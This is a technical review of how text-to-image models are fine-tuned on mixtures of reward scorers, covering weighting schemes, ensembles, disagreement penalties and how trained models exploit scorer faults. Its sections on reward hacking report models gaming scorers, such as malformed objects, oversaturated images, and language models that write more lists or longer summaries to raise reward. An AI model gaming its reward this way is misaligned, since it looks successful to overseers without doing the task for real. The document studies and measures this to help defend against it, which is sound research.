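|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HP alone | 52.5% | 90.3% | 36.2% | 13.7% | 4.1% |
| Sum, 1:1:1:1 | 51.1% | 52.1% | 26.6% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Sum, 2:3:2:3 | 50.8% | 56.4% | 28.3% | 13.4% | 2.6% |
| Sum, 4:4:1:1 | 52.0% | 57.2% | 29.5% | 12.4% | 3.7% |
| Pareto targets | 56.4% | 85.2% | 48.0% | 17.1% | 2.4% |

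Changing the weights made little difference, and no weighted sum improved more images on all four scores than HP did alone. The Pareto method did better, but for 83% of images at least one score still did not improve.

The headline result is a gain of 11 percentage points in the share of images that improve on both ICT and HP, but it depends on a figure that can't be right. With HP alone, 52.5% of images improve on ICT and 90.3% on HP, so at least 42.7% must improve on both, yet the reported figure is 36.2%. In the other complete rows of the full results, the joint figure is within 2.5 points of the product of the two separate ones. For HP alone that product is 47.3%, which would put it almost level with the Pareto method.

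The human ratings are better evidence. Ten annotators compared images for 300 prompts and preferred the Pareto method to the 2:3:2:3 sum in 79.6% of cases, to the base model in 76.3% and to HP alone in 61.3%. HP alone came closest, which fits the claim that the reliability of scorers matters more than their number. But the Pareto method finished its training on ICT and HP only, while the sums kept all four scorers. Comparing it with a plain sum of ICT and HP would show how much of the gain comes from the Pareto targets and how much from dropping the weak scorers.

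### Setting the weights after training

Other methods keep the weighted sum but let the user choose the weights for each image. Training a separate model for every set of weights is impractical, because even in steps of 0.1 there are 11 ways to divide the weight between two scorers and 286 ways to divide it among four. Rewarded soups, a method from 2023, needs only one model per scorer. According to *Sample Reward Soups* (2026), the developer trains each model on its own scorer and then averages the models' parameters using the user's weights.

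A soup runs as fast as a single model, but the models in it must share an architecture, and averaging their parameters may not give the same behavior as training one model on the averaged scores. In the tests by Ba and colleagues, an equal soup of four models improved 11.2% of images on all four scores, slightly fewer than the equal-weight sum did.

Zhang, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Step-level Denoising-time Diffusion Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, combine the models' predictions instead of their parameters. Each model is again trained on one scorer, with a penalty for leaving the base model at every denoising step. The best distribution for a step has the same form as before,

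$$p_k(x_{t-1} \mid x_t) \propto p_{\text{base}}(x_{t-1} \mid x_t)\, e^{Q_k/\beta},$$

where $Q_k$ is the average score on scorer $k$ if the base model finishes the image from $x_{t-1}$. Raising each distribution to the power of its weight and multiplying them gives

$$\prod_k p_k^{w_k} \propto p_{\text{base}}\, e^{\sum_k w_k Q_k/\beta},$$

because the weights add up to 1. This is the best distribution for the weighted sum, and no further training was needed to get it.

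In practice each model predicts a normal distribution for the next, slightly cleaner image, with mean $\mu_k$ and variance $\sigma_k^2$. The combined distribution is also normal:

$$\frac{1}{\sigma_w^2} = \sum_k \frac{w_k}{\sigma_k^2}, \qquad \mu_w = \sigma_w^2 \sum_k \frac{w_k \mu_k}{\sigma_k^2}.$$

Suppose two equally weighted models predict 1 and 3 for some value, with variances of 1 and 4. The combined mean is 1.4, closer to the more certain model's prediction.

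Zhang and colleagues prove that this adds no approximation error, but their proof is for their step-by-step objective and assumes that each single-scorer model is already optimal. Under the usual objective for finished images, each step depends on the average of $e^{R/\beta}$, while under theirs it depends on $e$ raised to the average of $R/\beta$. These differ whenever the outcome is still uncertain.

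They tested the method on Stable Diffusion 1.5, an old model, with prompts about unusual colours. The scorers were ImageReward and VILA, which scores aesthetics. They rescaled VILA's scores to a range similar to ImageReward's. Each cell shows the average ImageReward score, then the average VILA score.

| ImageReward's weight | Combined predictions | Rewarded soup |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.40, 0.52 | 0.24, 0.37 |
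| 0.5 | 0.61, 0.26 | 0.38, 0.04 |
| 0.8 | 0.65, 0.02 | 0.65, −0.12 |

The base model scored 0.22 and −0.15. Combining predictions is clearly better than the soup here, but it takes 10.1 seconds per image instead of 5.1 because both models run at every step. With four scorers, four models would have to run. The evaluation used only the scorers from training, so it's unclear whether people would see the improvement.

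The weights also don't reliably predict what the user gets. With equal weights, the weighted sum is 0.435 at a setting of 0.5 and 0.46 at a setting of 0.2. The penalty for leaving the base model can explain this, since the optimum depends on that penalty as well as the sum. Even so, a user who values the two scores equally would do better with the slider at 0.2 than in the middle.

*Sample Reward Soups* trains no models. At each denoising step, the sampler tries several small random changes, scores the results and shifts the image in the directions that scored well. It finds a direction for each scorer separately, then blends the directions using whatever weights the user wants. With ordinary weighted sums, covering 11 balances of two scorers takes 20 score evaluations for each random change at each step. Sharing evaluations across all the balances reduces this to 2. Sharing works best in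 the early steps, when the differently weighted images are still alike. In tests, it cut the evaluations needed for a comparable range of results by a factor of 1.8 to 2.7.

All of these methods give the user a choice of weighted sums, so none of them reliably produces C. Even multiplying two models' distributions does not favour images that are acceptable on both criteria. With $\beta = 0.1$ and equal base probabilities, a model trained for faithfulness produces A 98.1% of the time, C 1.8% and B 0.1%, and a model trained for aesthetics has the figures for A and B swapped. Multiplying these distributions with equal weights gives 38.4% for A, 38.4% for B and 23.3% for C, the same as in the earlier table.

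### Moving weight between denoising steps

In ReCAST, Chen and colleagues replace the list of weights with a matrix that has a row for each scorer and a column for each of the $T$ denoising steps, so that a scorer can count more at some steps than at others. The reward at step $t$ is

$$R_t(x,c) = \sum_k T\, W_{k,t}\, R_k(x,c),$$

subject to two constraints:

$$\sum_t W_{k,t} = w_k, \qquad \sum_k W_{k,t} = \frac{1}{T}.$$

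The first constraint fixes each scorer's total weight across steps. The second fixes each step's total weight across scorers, which stops training from concentrating on a few steps. Ordinary fixed weights are the special case $W_{k,t} = w_k/T$.

The matrix comes from the noise experiment described in the previous section. Let $m_{k,t}$ be the denoised images' average score on scorer $k$ when the added noise reaches step $t$. The scorer's gain at that step is

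$$g_{k,t} = \log \frac{m_{k,t-1}}{m_{k,t}}.$$

If one more step of noise lowers the average score from 0.9 to 0.6, the gain is about 0.41. If the score stays the same, the gain is zero. ReCAST divides each scorer's gains by their mean, so that only the pattern over the steps matters, and sets

$$W_{k,t} = a_k\, e^{\bar g_{k,t}}\, b_t,$$

where $\bar g_{k,t}$ is the rescaled gain. Repeatedly rescaling the rows and columns finds the factors $a_k$ and $b_t$ that satisfy both constraints.

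For example, suppose two equally weighted scorers are used at two steps, one noisy and one cleaner. The first scorer has rescaled gains of 1.5 at the noisy step and 0.5 at the cleaner one, and the second has gains of 1 at both. With fixed weights, each scorer gets a weight of 0.25 at each step. With ReCAST, the first scorer gets 0.31 at the noisy step and 0.19 at the cleaner one. The second gets 0.19 and 0.31, even though its gains are the same at both steps, because the weights at each step must add up to 0.5.

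At each step the reward is still a weighted sum, so ReCAST can't favour C over both A and B either. It may still help, because the early, noisy steps settle the layout and the later ones settle the fine detail. Training could push the layout toward faithfulness and the detail toward good looks, which could produce a new image that beats C on both scores.

The table shows the comparison with fixed weights for each setting, using the runs that included the text-reading program. The weights were either equal or doubled for one scorer. The weighted sums and text accuracies are averages over the three random seeds. For the last column, a vision-language model compared the two methods' images for 1,000 prompts.

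| Scorer with double weight | Weighted sum, fixed | Weighted sum, ReCAST | Text accuracy, fixed | Text accuracy, ReCAST | Judge prefers ReCAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.387 | 2.435 | 0.894 | 0.908 | 65.4% |
| Text reader | 3.251 | 3.383 | 0.910 | 0.944 | 55.8% |
| PickScore | 3.259 | 3.338 | 0.854 | 0.907 | 47.8% |
| HPSv2 | 2.709 | 2.720 | 0.908 | 0.869 | 53.7% |
| CLIPScore | 2.727 | 2.723 | 0.900 | 0.874 | 63.3% |

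ReCAST improved all four training scores in the first three settings but lost some text accuracy in the last two. Doubling a scorer's weight had surprisingly little effect in the runs with fixed weights. It raised text accuracy by 0.016 over the equal-weight runs, where the standard deviation between seeds was 0.051.

A separate test with one seed measured the two parts of the improvement. Moving each scorer's weight to its best steps raised the average sum by 0.068, and keeping the steps' totals equal added another 0.031. ReCAST computes the matrix only once, before training, so the matrix may fit later stages less well. When Chen and colleagues repeated the measurement on a trained model, the total gain over all four scorers had fallen to 3% of its original value.

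In the GenEval runs, fixed weights and ReCAST tied on the training scores, but the model trained with fixed weights scored below the base model on three of the four held-out scorers. Its average HPSv3 score, for example, fell from 9.19 to 8.02. The model trained with ReCAST scored above the base model on two of those three, but its HPSv3 score still fell to 8.58.

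## How do models game a mixture, and does adding scorers stop it?

A model can raise the mixture's score without improving its images, either by exploiting one scorer so strongly that the gain outweighs the losses on the others, or by exploiting a fault that all the scorers share. Better weights can help in the first case but not the second.

Two prompts from the benchmark by Kim and colleagues show the difference. For each prompt, annotators labelled one image a good match and another a bad one.

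| Prompt | Annotators' label | CLIP | ImageReward | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An apple and a deer | Good | 0.379 | 0.800 | 0.227 |
| An apple and a deer | Bad | 0.360 | 1.453 | 0.208 |
| A book and a teddy bear | Good | 0.324 | 1.288 | 0.223 |
| A book and a teddy bear | Bad | 0.352 | 1.459 | 0.225 |

For the apple and the deer, CLIP and PickScore rank the images correctly and ImageReward doesn't. With ReNO's weights, ImageReward's error still puts the bad image ahead. It adds 0.653 to that image's lead, while PickScore and CLIP subtract only 0.095 and 0.019. HPSv2, the fourth scorer in the mixture, would have to score the good image about 0.11 higher to reverse the order, which is more than half its usual range.

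Different weights would fix this. The good image's 1.9-point lead on PickScore's larger scale predicts that 87% of people would prefer it, while the bad image's lead on ImageReward predicts that 66% would prefer that one. If the weights counted these predicted preferences equally, the good image would win easily.

For the book and the teddy bear, all three scorers give the bad image the higher score, and so does BLIP-2, the other scorer Kim and colleagues tested. Every mixture of the four with positive weights therefore also scores the bad image higher.

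### When one scorer outweighs the rest

Suppose four standardised scorers each have a weight of 1. A change to the images raises one score by 5 because of a fault in that scorer, and lowers the other three by 1 each. The sum rises by 2, so training favours the change even though three of the four scores fall. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), which studies language models, argues that plain averages have the same weakness, because a model can exploit one scorer that overrates an output even if the others score it accurately.

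Adding scorers dilutes the fault. In an average of ten, the same faulty gain of 5 adds only 0.5, and a fall of about 0.56 in each of the other nine scores cancels it. But if the other scores don't change, dilution offers little protection in group-relative training, because standardising restores the advantages to full size.

### When scorers share a fault

A simple model of scoring errors shows how much adding scorers can help when their errors are correlated. Let each of $n$ scorers have an error with variance $s^2$, and let every pair of errors have correlation $r$. The variance of the average error is the sum of all variances and covariances divided by $n^2$:

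$$\frac{n s^2 + n(n-1) r s^2}{n^2} = s^2\left(r + \frac{1-r}{n}\right).$$

The part in $(1-r)/n$ shrinks as the number of scorers grows, but $r$ does not. With four scorers and a correlation of 0.6, the variance is

$$s^2\left(0.6 + \frac{0.4}{4}\right) = 0.7\,s^2.$$

The error's standard deviation (its typical size) therefore falls by only 16%, whereas four independent scorers would halve it. The four correlated scorers reduce the variance as much as 1.4 independent ones would.

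To see the effect on selection, we can assume that true quality also has variance $s^2$, that it is independent of the errors and that both are normally distributed. When an image scores well above average, the share of its lead that reflects real quality is then, on average, $1/(1+v)$, where $v$ is the error variance divided by $s^2$.

| Number of scorers | Error variance, independent errors | Real share of the lead | Error variance, correlation 0.6 | Real share of the lead |
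|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 50% | 1.00 | 50% |
| 4 | 0.25 | 80% | 0.70 | 59% |
| 8 | 0.125 | 89% | 0.65 | 61% |
| Unlimited | 0 | 100% | 0.60 | 63% |

Doubling the number of correlated scorers from four to eight adds less than two percentage points. Replacing one of them with a scorer that makes different mistakes could help more, even if that scorer is less accurate on its own.

The correlation of 0.6 is only an example, and a value measured on ordinary images could be misleading because training moves toward images with high combined scores. As scorers are added, exploiting a fault in just one of them becomes a less effective way to raise the combined score, but a fault they all share keeps its full effect.

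### Evidence from language models

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested this directly on language models before most of the image work. In *Helping or Herding?*, they trained five copies of the same language model from scratch with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each copy five times as a reward model. This let them compare five-member ensembles whose members came from different pretrained copies with ensembles whose members shared one copy and differed only in fine-tuning.

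The ensembles picked the best of several summaries of Reddit posts, and a larger reward model compared the chosen summaries with ordinary outputs. At the largest scorer size, summaries chosen by a single scorer won 85.3% of comparisons, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble whose members started from the same pretrained copy and 90% for one whose members were pretrained separately. Most of the benefit therefore came from varying the pretraining, even though the separate copies had the same design and data source.

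The ensembles did not stop reward hacking in reinforcement learning. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant to be helpful, about half its answers were lists, compared with roughly 8% of the answers in the preference data. When they trained a summarization model for quality, its summaries doubled in length. Training for factual accuracy made summaries shorter and led the model to leave out numbers, which reduced the chances of error. All the reward models in the ensemble rewarded these patterns, so averaging their scores had no effect. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reward models can give usefully different scores in borderline cases but make the same mistakes on outputs far from their training data.

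PickScore and HPSv2 share a backbone, so they resemble the weaker kind of ensemble. However, they were trained on different preference data, which should make them more varied than two fine-tuning runs on the same data.

### Penalties for disagreement

When scorers disagree about an image, at least one of them is probably wrong, so a developer can reduce the image's reward. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* tests two ways to do this. One uses only the lowest score, and the other uses the average score minus a multiple of the variance between the scores.

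Kim and colleagues apply the variance rule to text-to-image models. After rescaling each scorer's output to lie between 0 and 1, they use

$$R_\lambda = \bar{R} - \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} (R'_k - \bar{R})^2,$$

where $R'_k$ is the rescaled score, $\bar{R}$ the average over the $K$ scorers and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty. If two scorers give an image 0.9 and 0.5, the average is 0.7 and the variance is 0.04, so with $\lambda = 1$ the reward is 0.66. The lowest-score rule would give 0.5. An image with two scores of 0.95 loses nothing under either rule, even if both scores come from the same mistake.

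Fine-tuning on the new reward produced twice as many wins as the ordinary scorers when people judged how well images matched their prompts. That result is for the whole method, including the rescaling. The ablation adds ImageReward and the penalty in one step, so the penalty's own contribution is unknown.

Evidence from language models suggests that the choice of rule for combining scorers may make little difference. Eisenstein and colleagues compared the mean, the median, the minimum and the mean minus the standard deviation, and found only small differences. The plain mean was usually at or near the top, and the minimum was generally worse. They also point out that the minimum and median are meaningless if each scorer has its own arbitrary zero for every prompt, as scorers trained with Bradley–Terry can. They therefore had to train their reward models to keep scores centred near zero. Off-the-shelf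 image scorers lack that correction, so a developer would have to standardise their scores within each prompt before using the minimum or median.

He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, use disagreement to decide which images need a penalty for drifting away from the base model. They train on one reward and watch two other scorers, ImageReward and the aesthetic predictor. For each image, they calculate

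$$U(x) = w(R(x)) - \frac{1}{2}\big[w(R_1(x)) + w(R_2(x))\big],$$

where $w$ is the share of the other images in the batch that it beats on a given scorer, $R$ is the training reward, and $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the other two scorers. An image that beats 95% of the batch on the training reward but only 30% and 40% on the others gets $0.95 - 0.35 = 0.60$. The penalty applies only to the images with the highest values, about 10% of the batch.

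The method also updates the reference copy of the model during training and increases the advantages of good images that differ from the rest of their group. The table shows results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium after 600 steps of training on text accuracy. Diversity is the average difference between images for the same prompt, measured by a separate vision network.

| Training | Text accuracy | PickScore | HPSv3 | Diversity |
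|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 22.40 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| No drift penalty | 0.93 | 21.82 | 8.11 | 18.15 |
| Weak penalty on every image | 0.86 | 22.45 | 9.89 | 21.32 |
| GARDO | 0.92 | 22.41 | 9.75 | 21.60 |

GARDO kept nearly all the gain in text accuracy without lowering the other scores. PickScore and HPSv3 are better evidence of this than ImageReward and the aesthetic predictor, because the latter two help decide where the penalty applies, even though He and colleagues also list them as "unseen". Without the diversity bonus, HPSv3 fell to 9.22, so part of the protection comes from that bonus rather than from disagreement among the scorers. When trained on GenEval, GARDO had an HPSv3 score of 9.27, far above the 6.73 without a penalty but still below the base model's.

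He et al. also compare GARDO with a weighted sum that gives 0.8 to text accuracy and 0.1 each to ImageReward and the aesthetic score. Text accuracy rose more slowly with the sum than with GARDO. That is a drawback, but it doesn't show which method better preserved image quality. Some developers use a veto against reward hacking, as in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026).

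### Malformed objects

The clearest evidence of a shared fault in image scorers comes from Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Janus-Pro, a model that interprets and generates images, with four different rewards: HPS; Grounding DINO (an object detector that checks whether the requested objects appear); a vision-language model that judges prompt match; and HPS combined with Grounding DINO. They trained for about 3,000 steps and tracked the results with eight automatic measures.

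Training on a single reward mainly improved measures similar to that reward. Training on HPS raised HPS and the aesthetic score but lowered the two measures of prompt match that were also used as rewards. Training on the detector or the prompt-match model had the opposite effect. PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward did not rise consistently under any reward.

The combined reward gave steadier and more moderate gains, but the pictures remained oversaturated and unrealistic. Hong and colleagues say that training was still "biased toward HPS gains", which fits the account of one scorer outweighing another. They also found malformed objects, including bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head, under all four rewards, none of which reliably penalised these faults.

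To test the scorers directly, they collected 202 pairs of images, each with one normal picture and one containing a visible fault. A scorer got one point for preferring the normal picture and half a point for a tie.

| Scorer | Right | Tied | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANIQA (image quality) | 80 | 0 | 122 | 39% |
| Aesthetic predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| DeQA (image quality) | 104 | 0 | 98 | 51% |
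| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| Prompt-match model | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

HPS did about as well as chance at scoring the faulty image lower. The aesthetic predictor and MANIQA more often scored it higher, so adding either to a mixture could make the problem worse.

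When Grounding DINO gave the two images in a pair different scores, it was right in 46 of 59 cases, or 78%. But it tied on another 143 pairs, and a mixture of Grounding DINO and HPS would rank those by HPS alone. This probably helps explain why the combined reward still led to malformed objects. In one pair, for a prompt about rubber-soled shoes and a wooden chair, HPS gave the faulty image 0.336 and the normal one 0.329. Grounding DINO and the prompt-match model both tied, so a weighted sum of the three would have favored the faulty image with any positive weights.

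ArtifactReward, the last scorer in the table, is Hong and colleagues' remedy. It asks an existing vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whether an image contains unrealistic faults. The score is the probability of "no" as a share of the total for "yes" and "no":

$$R_{\text{artifact}} = \frac{p_{\text{no}}}{p_{\text{yes}} + p_{\text{no}}}.$$

Building it took only about 200 labelled images and no changes to the network. An automatic procedure started with a simple question, collected the images that were answered wrongly, and had a language model suggest better wording. It kept the versions that best predicted the labels, then repeated these steps. The final question covers lighting, blending and object placement, and includes an instruction to ignore deliberate artistic effects. Its 80% accuracy may be slightly inflated, because the procedure tuned the question on the same kind of fault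 that the test measures.

They then added ArtifactReward to the training rewards. The results below are for the smaller Janus-Pro model, which has one billion parameters. GPT-4o rated the images on WISE, a benchmark of prompts that require world knowledge.

| Training reward | Consistency with the prompt | Realism | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| HPS | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
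| HPS + ArtifactReward | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| HPS + Grounding DINO | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| HPS + Grounding DINO + ArtifactReward | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Four scorers (T2I-R1) | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| Four scorers + ArtifactReward | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

Adding ArtifactReward to the pair raised realism from 0.48 to 0.58 and lowered aesthetics from 0.60 to 0.52. Hong and colleagues attribute the drop in aesthetics to less exaggerated colour. The choice of scorer mattered much more than the number of scorers. Adding ArtifactReward to HPS raised realism by 0.12, while T2I-R1, an existing recipe that combines HPS with three other scorers, scored only 0.04 higher than HPS alone.

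The table's results also only partly support the claim of reward hacking. Every reward made the small model's images more realistic than before training, despite the malformed objects. The harm is clearer in the seven-billion-parameter version, where training on HPS alone lowered realism from 0.55 to 0.47. Training on HPS and Grounding DINO raised it to 0.57, and ArtifactReward raised it further to 0.65.

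Whether ArtifactReward improved the larger model overall depends on another set of fixed weights. WISE's total weights consistency at 0.7, realism at 0.2 and aesthetics at 0.1. With these weights, adding ArtifactReward to the pair raised the total from 0.516 to 0.523. With equal weights, the total would have fallen slightly, because aesthetics fell by 0.088 while realism rose by only 0.077.

The pair's benefit was much smaller on a second benchmark. The small model's visual-quality score, assigned by a fine-tuned vision-language model, rose only from 0.448 to 0.449. Both benchmarks rely on automatic judges, so a comparison by people would be useful. ArtifactReward is also a fixed scorer, and longer training could teach a model to exploit the scorer's faults.

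### Nine scorers with opposite tastes

Yuan and colleagues tested a larger mixture for inpainting. They generated 16 candidates for each masked picture and ranked them separately with each of nine scorers: CLIPScore, ImageReward, PickScore, HPSv2, HPSv3, the aesthetic predictor, VQAScore, UnifiedReward and Perception Encoder, a newer network trained to match images with text. They then used the average of the nine ranks to choose which image to label preferred and which to label rejected.

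Averaging ranks limits how much one scorer can contribute. With nine scorers, an image that moves from eighth place to first under one of them improves its mean rank by 7/9, or 0.78, however extreme its new score is. If it also drops one place under each of the other eight, its mean rank worsens by 8/9, or 0.89, which outweighs the gain. But averaging ranks doesn't protect against a preference that most of the scorers share.

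Yuan and colleagues trained two inpainting models, BrushNet and FLUX.1 Fill, on the resulting pairs, and repeated the training with pairs chosen by each scorer alone. GPT-4 rated the results from 0 to 100, with up to 40 points for aesthetics and 30 each for structure and prompt match. The table gives these ratings on two benchmarks.

| Pairs chosen by | BrushNet, BrushBench | BrushNet, EditBench | FLUX.1 Fill, BrushBench | FLUX.1 Fill, EditBench |
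|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 79.4 | 57.0 | 83.9 | 67.0 |
| Random choice | 79.2 | 56.8 | 83.5 | 66.9 |
| HPSv2 | 79.9 | 57.7 | 84.7 | 68.2 |
| PickScore | 82.7 | 59.6 | 84.2 | 67.1 |
| All nine scorers | 82.2 | 59.0 | 84.6 | 67.5 |

The ensemble came second in three of the four columns and sixth in the last. PickScore was best for BrushNet and HPSv2 for FLUX.1 Fill, so a developer who knew the right scorer for a model could do better without a mixture.

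The ensemble is useful mainly when the developer doesn't know. Its smallest gain over no training was 0.57 points, compared with 0.12 for PickScore. But PickScore's average gain over the four columns was slightly larger, at 1.55 points against 1.50. Some of these differences may be noise, because when Yuan and colleagues repeated GPT-4's ratings of the untrained models, the standard deviations ranged from about 0.4 to 1.2 points.

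The best scorer depends on the model being trained, because PickScore and HPSv2 push images in different directions. Yuan and colleagues describe HPSv2 as favouring bright light, complex compositions and vivid colours, and PickScore as favouring the opposite. Training on HPSv2 made BrushNet's already vivid pictures garish, but improved the plainer ones from FLUX.1 Fill.

They also had GPT-4 rate brightness, composition and colour. With BrushNet, the colour rating was 81.3 after training on HPSv2, 78.5 with the ensemble and 70.6 with PickScore. With FLUX.1 Fill, the order was the same, but the ratings were all between 69.8 and 71.0. Ratings from a second vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, had the same order but a smaller gap on BrushNet, with 85.6 for HPSv2 and 82.5 for PickScore.

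To find the cause, they sampled 1,000 pairs from each scorer's training data and had GPT-4 rate the images. In HPSv2's data, the preferred images scored higher than the rejected ones by 1.4 points on brightness, 3.6 on composition and 4.1 on colour. In PickScore's data, the differences were 0.0, 0.2 and −0.2.

These figures explain HPSv2's colour preference well, but not PickScore's. Data with almost no preference for vivid colours should produce a neutral scorer, not one that favours muted colours. PickScore may be close to neutral. The comparison of trained models doesn't include the untrained ones, so it can't show whether PickScore made pictures plainer or just didn't make them more vivid.

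### Weighted and calibrated versions

The ensemble reduced reward hacking but didn't end it, so Yuan and colleagues tried dropping VQAScore, the weakest scorer. They also tried weighting each scorer by the GPT-4 rating of the model trained on that scorer alone, either in direct proportion or through a softmax, which exaggerates the differences.

Two further versions changed the training loss. For a pair of images, let $m$ be the model's margin, meaning how strongly training has shifted it toward the preferred image and away from the rejected one. Ordinary DPO uses $-\log \sigma(m)$, which keeps falling as $m$ grows, so training always has a reason to push further. The new versions use

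$$\big[(R^w - R^l) - m\big]^2,$$

where $R^w$ and $R^l$ are the combined scores of the preferred and rejected images. If these are 0.85 and 0.25, the loss is lowest when $m$ is 0.6, and pushing further makes it worse. One version takes its scores from CaPO's win rates. The other, CaEN, uses ranks on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over the scorers.

With equal weights, CaEN's combined score ranks the candidates in the same order as the original mean rank. But it adds a target for how far training should go, which could limit reward hacking even when the scorers are wrong.

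The table shows GPT-4's ratings on BrushBench. They are higher than before because these runs used better training settings.

| Version | BrushNet | FLUX.1 Fill |
|---|---|---|
| Original ensemble | 83.1 | 87.6 |
| Without VQAScore | 83.7 | 89.0 |
| Weights in proportion to GPT-4's ratings | 83.5 | 89.2 |
| Softmax weights from GPT-4's ratings | 83.1 | 88.1 |
| CaPO | 83.7 | 88.5 |
| CaEN | 83.7 | 88.5 |

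Every change raised GPT-4's ratings at least a little. But those ratings had also set the weights in two of the versions, so the increase could simply mean that training had moved the model closer to GPT-4's preferences. Yuan and colleagues themselves warn that this kind of weighting may make reward hacking worse.

The proportional weights also seem too similar to explain their results. The nine scorers' earlier ratings are so close that the largest weight exceeds the smallest by at most about 5% with BrushNet and 2% with FLUX.1 Fill. Such small differences in weight should rarely alter which candidates come first and last, yet the rating for FLUX.1 Fill rose by 1.6 points. A softmax of the BrushBench ratings would give PickScore over half the weight with BrushNet, but the rating barely changed. Ordinary variation between training runs may account for much of the difference between versions.

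With CaEN, weights again had to be chosen by hand. Yuan and colleagues found that CaEN amplified the biases the scorers shared, so they raised the weights of CLIPScore and Perception Encoder to offset this. They had earlier stopped using both as judges, because training a model on pairs chosen by either one could lower the model's score on that same scorer. But a poor judge can still improve a mixture if its errors differ from those of the other scorers. Neither CLIPScore nor Perception Encoder learned from human preferences between generated images, so they probably don't share the other scorers' bias toward bright, vivid pictures.

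### What can detect reward hacking?

When a scorer shares a backbone with one used in training, a rise in its score is weak evidence that the images improved. Suppose the two scorers' errors have the same variance and a correlation of 0.6. If training raises the training score by one point only by exploiting that scorer's errors, the other score should rise by about 0.6 points even though the images are no better. A fall in the other score is more informative, because the shared errors would have raised it.

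This affects Yue and colleagues' comparison of PickScore alone, CLIP alone and an equal mixture of the two. They conclude from the held-out scores that combining rewards reduces overfitting to any single metric. The larger relative gain was on HPSv2.1, which shares PickScore's backbone. The gain on UnifiedReward was smaller but is better evidence, because UnifiedReward is a fine-tuned vision-language model.

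Eisenstein and colleagues measured the effect of a shared backbone in language models. When one reward model picked the best of several outputs, reward models fine-tuned from the same pretrained copy rated that output much higher than reward models from different copies did. Shared preference data caused a similar problem. A large reward model trained on the same data as the ensemble detected less reward hacking than PaLM 2, a general language model not trained on that data.

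Scores from several held-out scorers can all rise and still be misleading. As Yuan and colleagues trained on more pairs selected with HPSv2, or selected pairs from more candidates, scores from ImageReward, PickScore and the aesthetic predictor improved along with HPSv2's, but GPT-4's ratings fell sharply in the later stages.

General vision-language models have faults too, but they can check for specific problems that a preference scorer misses. A developer can ask about extra limbs or unnatural colours and get a reason along with a score. ArtifactReward can also check for such problems if it is kept out of the training reward. Hong and colleagues tracked it while training on the other rewards, and its score did not rise meaningfully even as those rewards increased.

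Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, list further signs of reward hacking, including grid-like textures, ignored instructions and huge text. They also warn that updating a scorer alongside the model can leave both with the same blind spots unless new human preferences are added.

Human evaluation is still necessary because most of these scorers are meant to predict human judgement. Automatic judges come close to it, but not close enough to replace people. On 500 pairs of inpainting results, GPT-4 agreed with volunteers 86% of the time, compared with 82% for HPSv2, 80% for PickScore and 77% for ImageReward.

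A judge's rate of agreement with people on ordinary image pairs can also overstate how well it will score a trained model's images, which may contain faults absent from the judge's own training data. New human ratings of those images avoid this problem.

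## Whose preferences does the mixture carry?

A preference scorer returns one number for each image, even when the people who supplied its training data disagreed. Optimising that number usually satisfies only one side of the disagreement.

### From a majority to a uniform style

Suppose 60% of a scorer's raters prefer a vivid style and 40% prefer a plain one. The Bradley–Terry formula fits their choices best when the vivid image leads by

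$$\ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} \approx 0.41.$$

The scorer would learn the same score advantage for vivid pictures whether 60% of raters consistently chose them and the rest consistently didn't, or every rater slightly preferred them and chose them 60% of the time.

Optimisation can turn this modest lead into a nearly uniform style. If the base model makes both styles equally often, the share of vivid images after training is $\sigma(0.41/\beta)$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the base model. At $\beta = 1$ the share is 60%, the same as among the raters. At $\beta = 0.1$ it is 98%, and at $\beta = 0.01$ almost every image is vivid.

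In group-relative training, the size of the majority may not matter. Suppose half the images in a group are vivid, half are plain, and they differ in nothing else. Standardising their scores gives the two halves advantages of 1 and −1. If only 51% of people prefer vivid images, those images lead by just 0.04 in score, but they get the same advantage as they would with a larger majority.

### What voting theory adds

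Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a Bradley–Terry scorer with unlimited data and complete freedom in assigning scores ranks options by their Borda count. An option's Borda count is the probability that a random rater prefers it to another random option. Ranking by Borda count is a known rule in social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups combine individual preferences.

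Suppose 55% of raters rank three styles as vivid, muted, plain, and the other 45% rank them as muted, plain, vivid.

| Style | Preferred to vivid | Preferred to muted | Preferred to plain | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vivid | – | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| Muted | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% |
| Plain | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% |

Muted wins, although most raters prefer vivid. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that Borda favours broadly acceptable options, which critics say helps bland options beat distinctive ones. The result also depends on which images are in the dataset. Without the plain images, which nobody ranks first, vivid would win.

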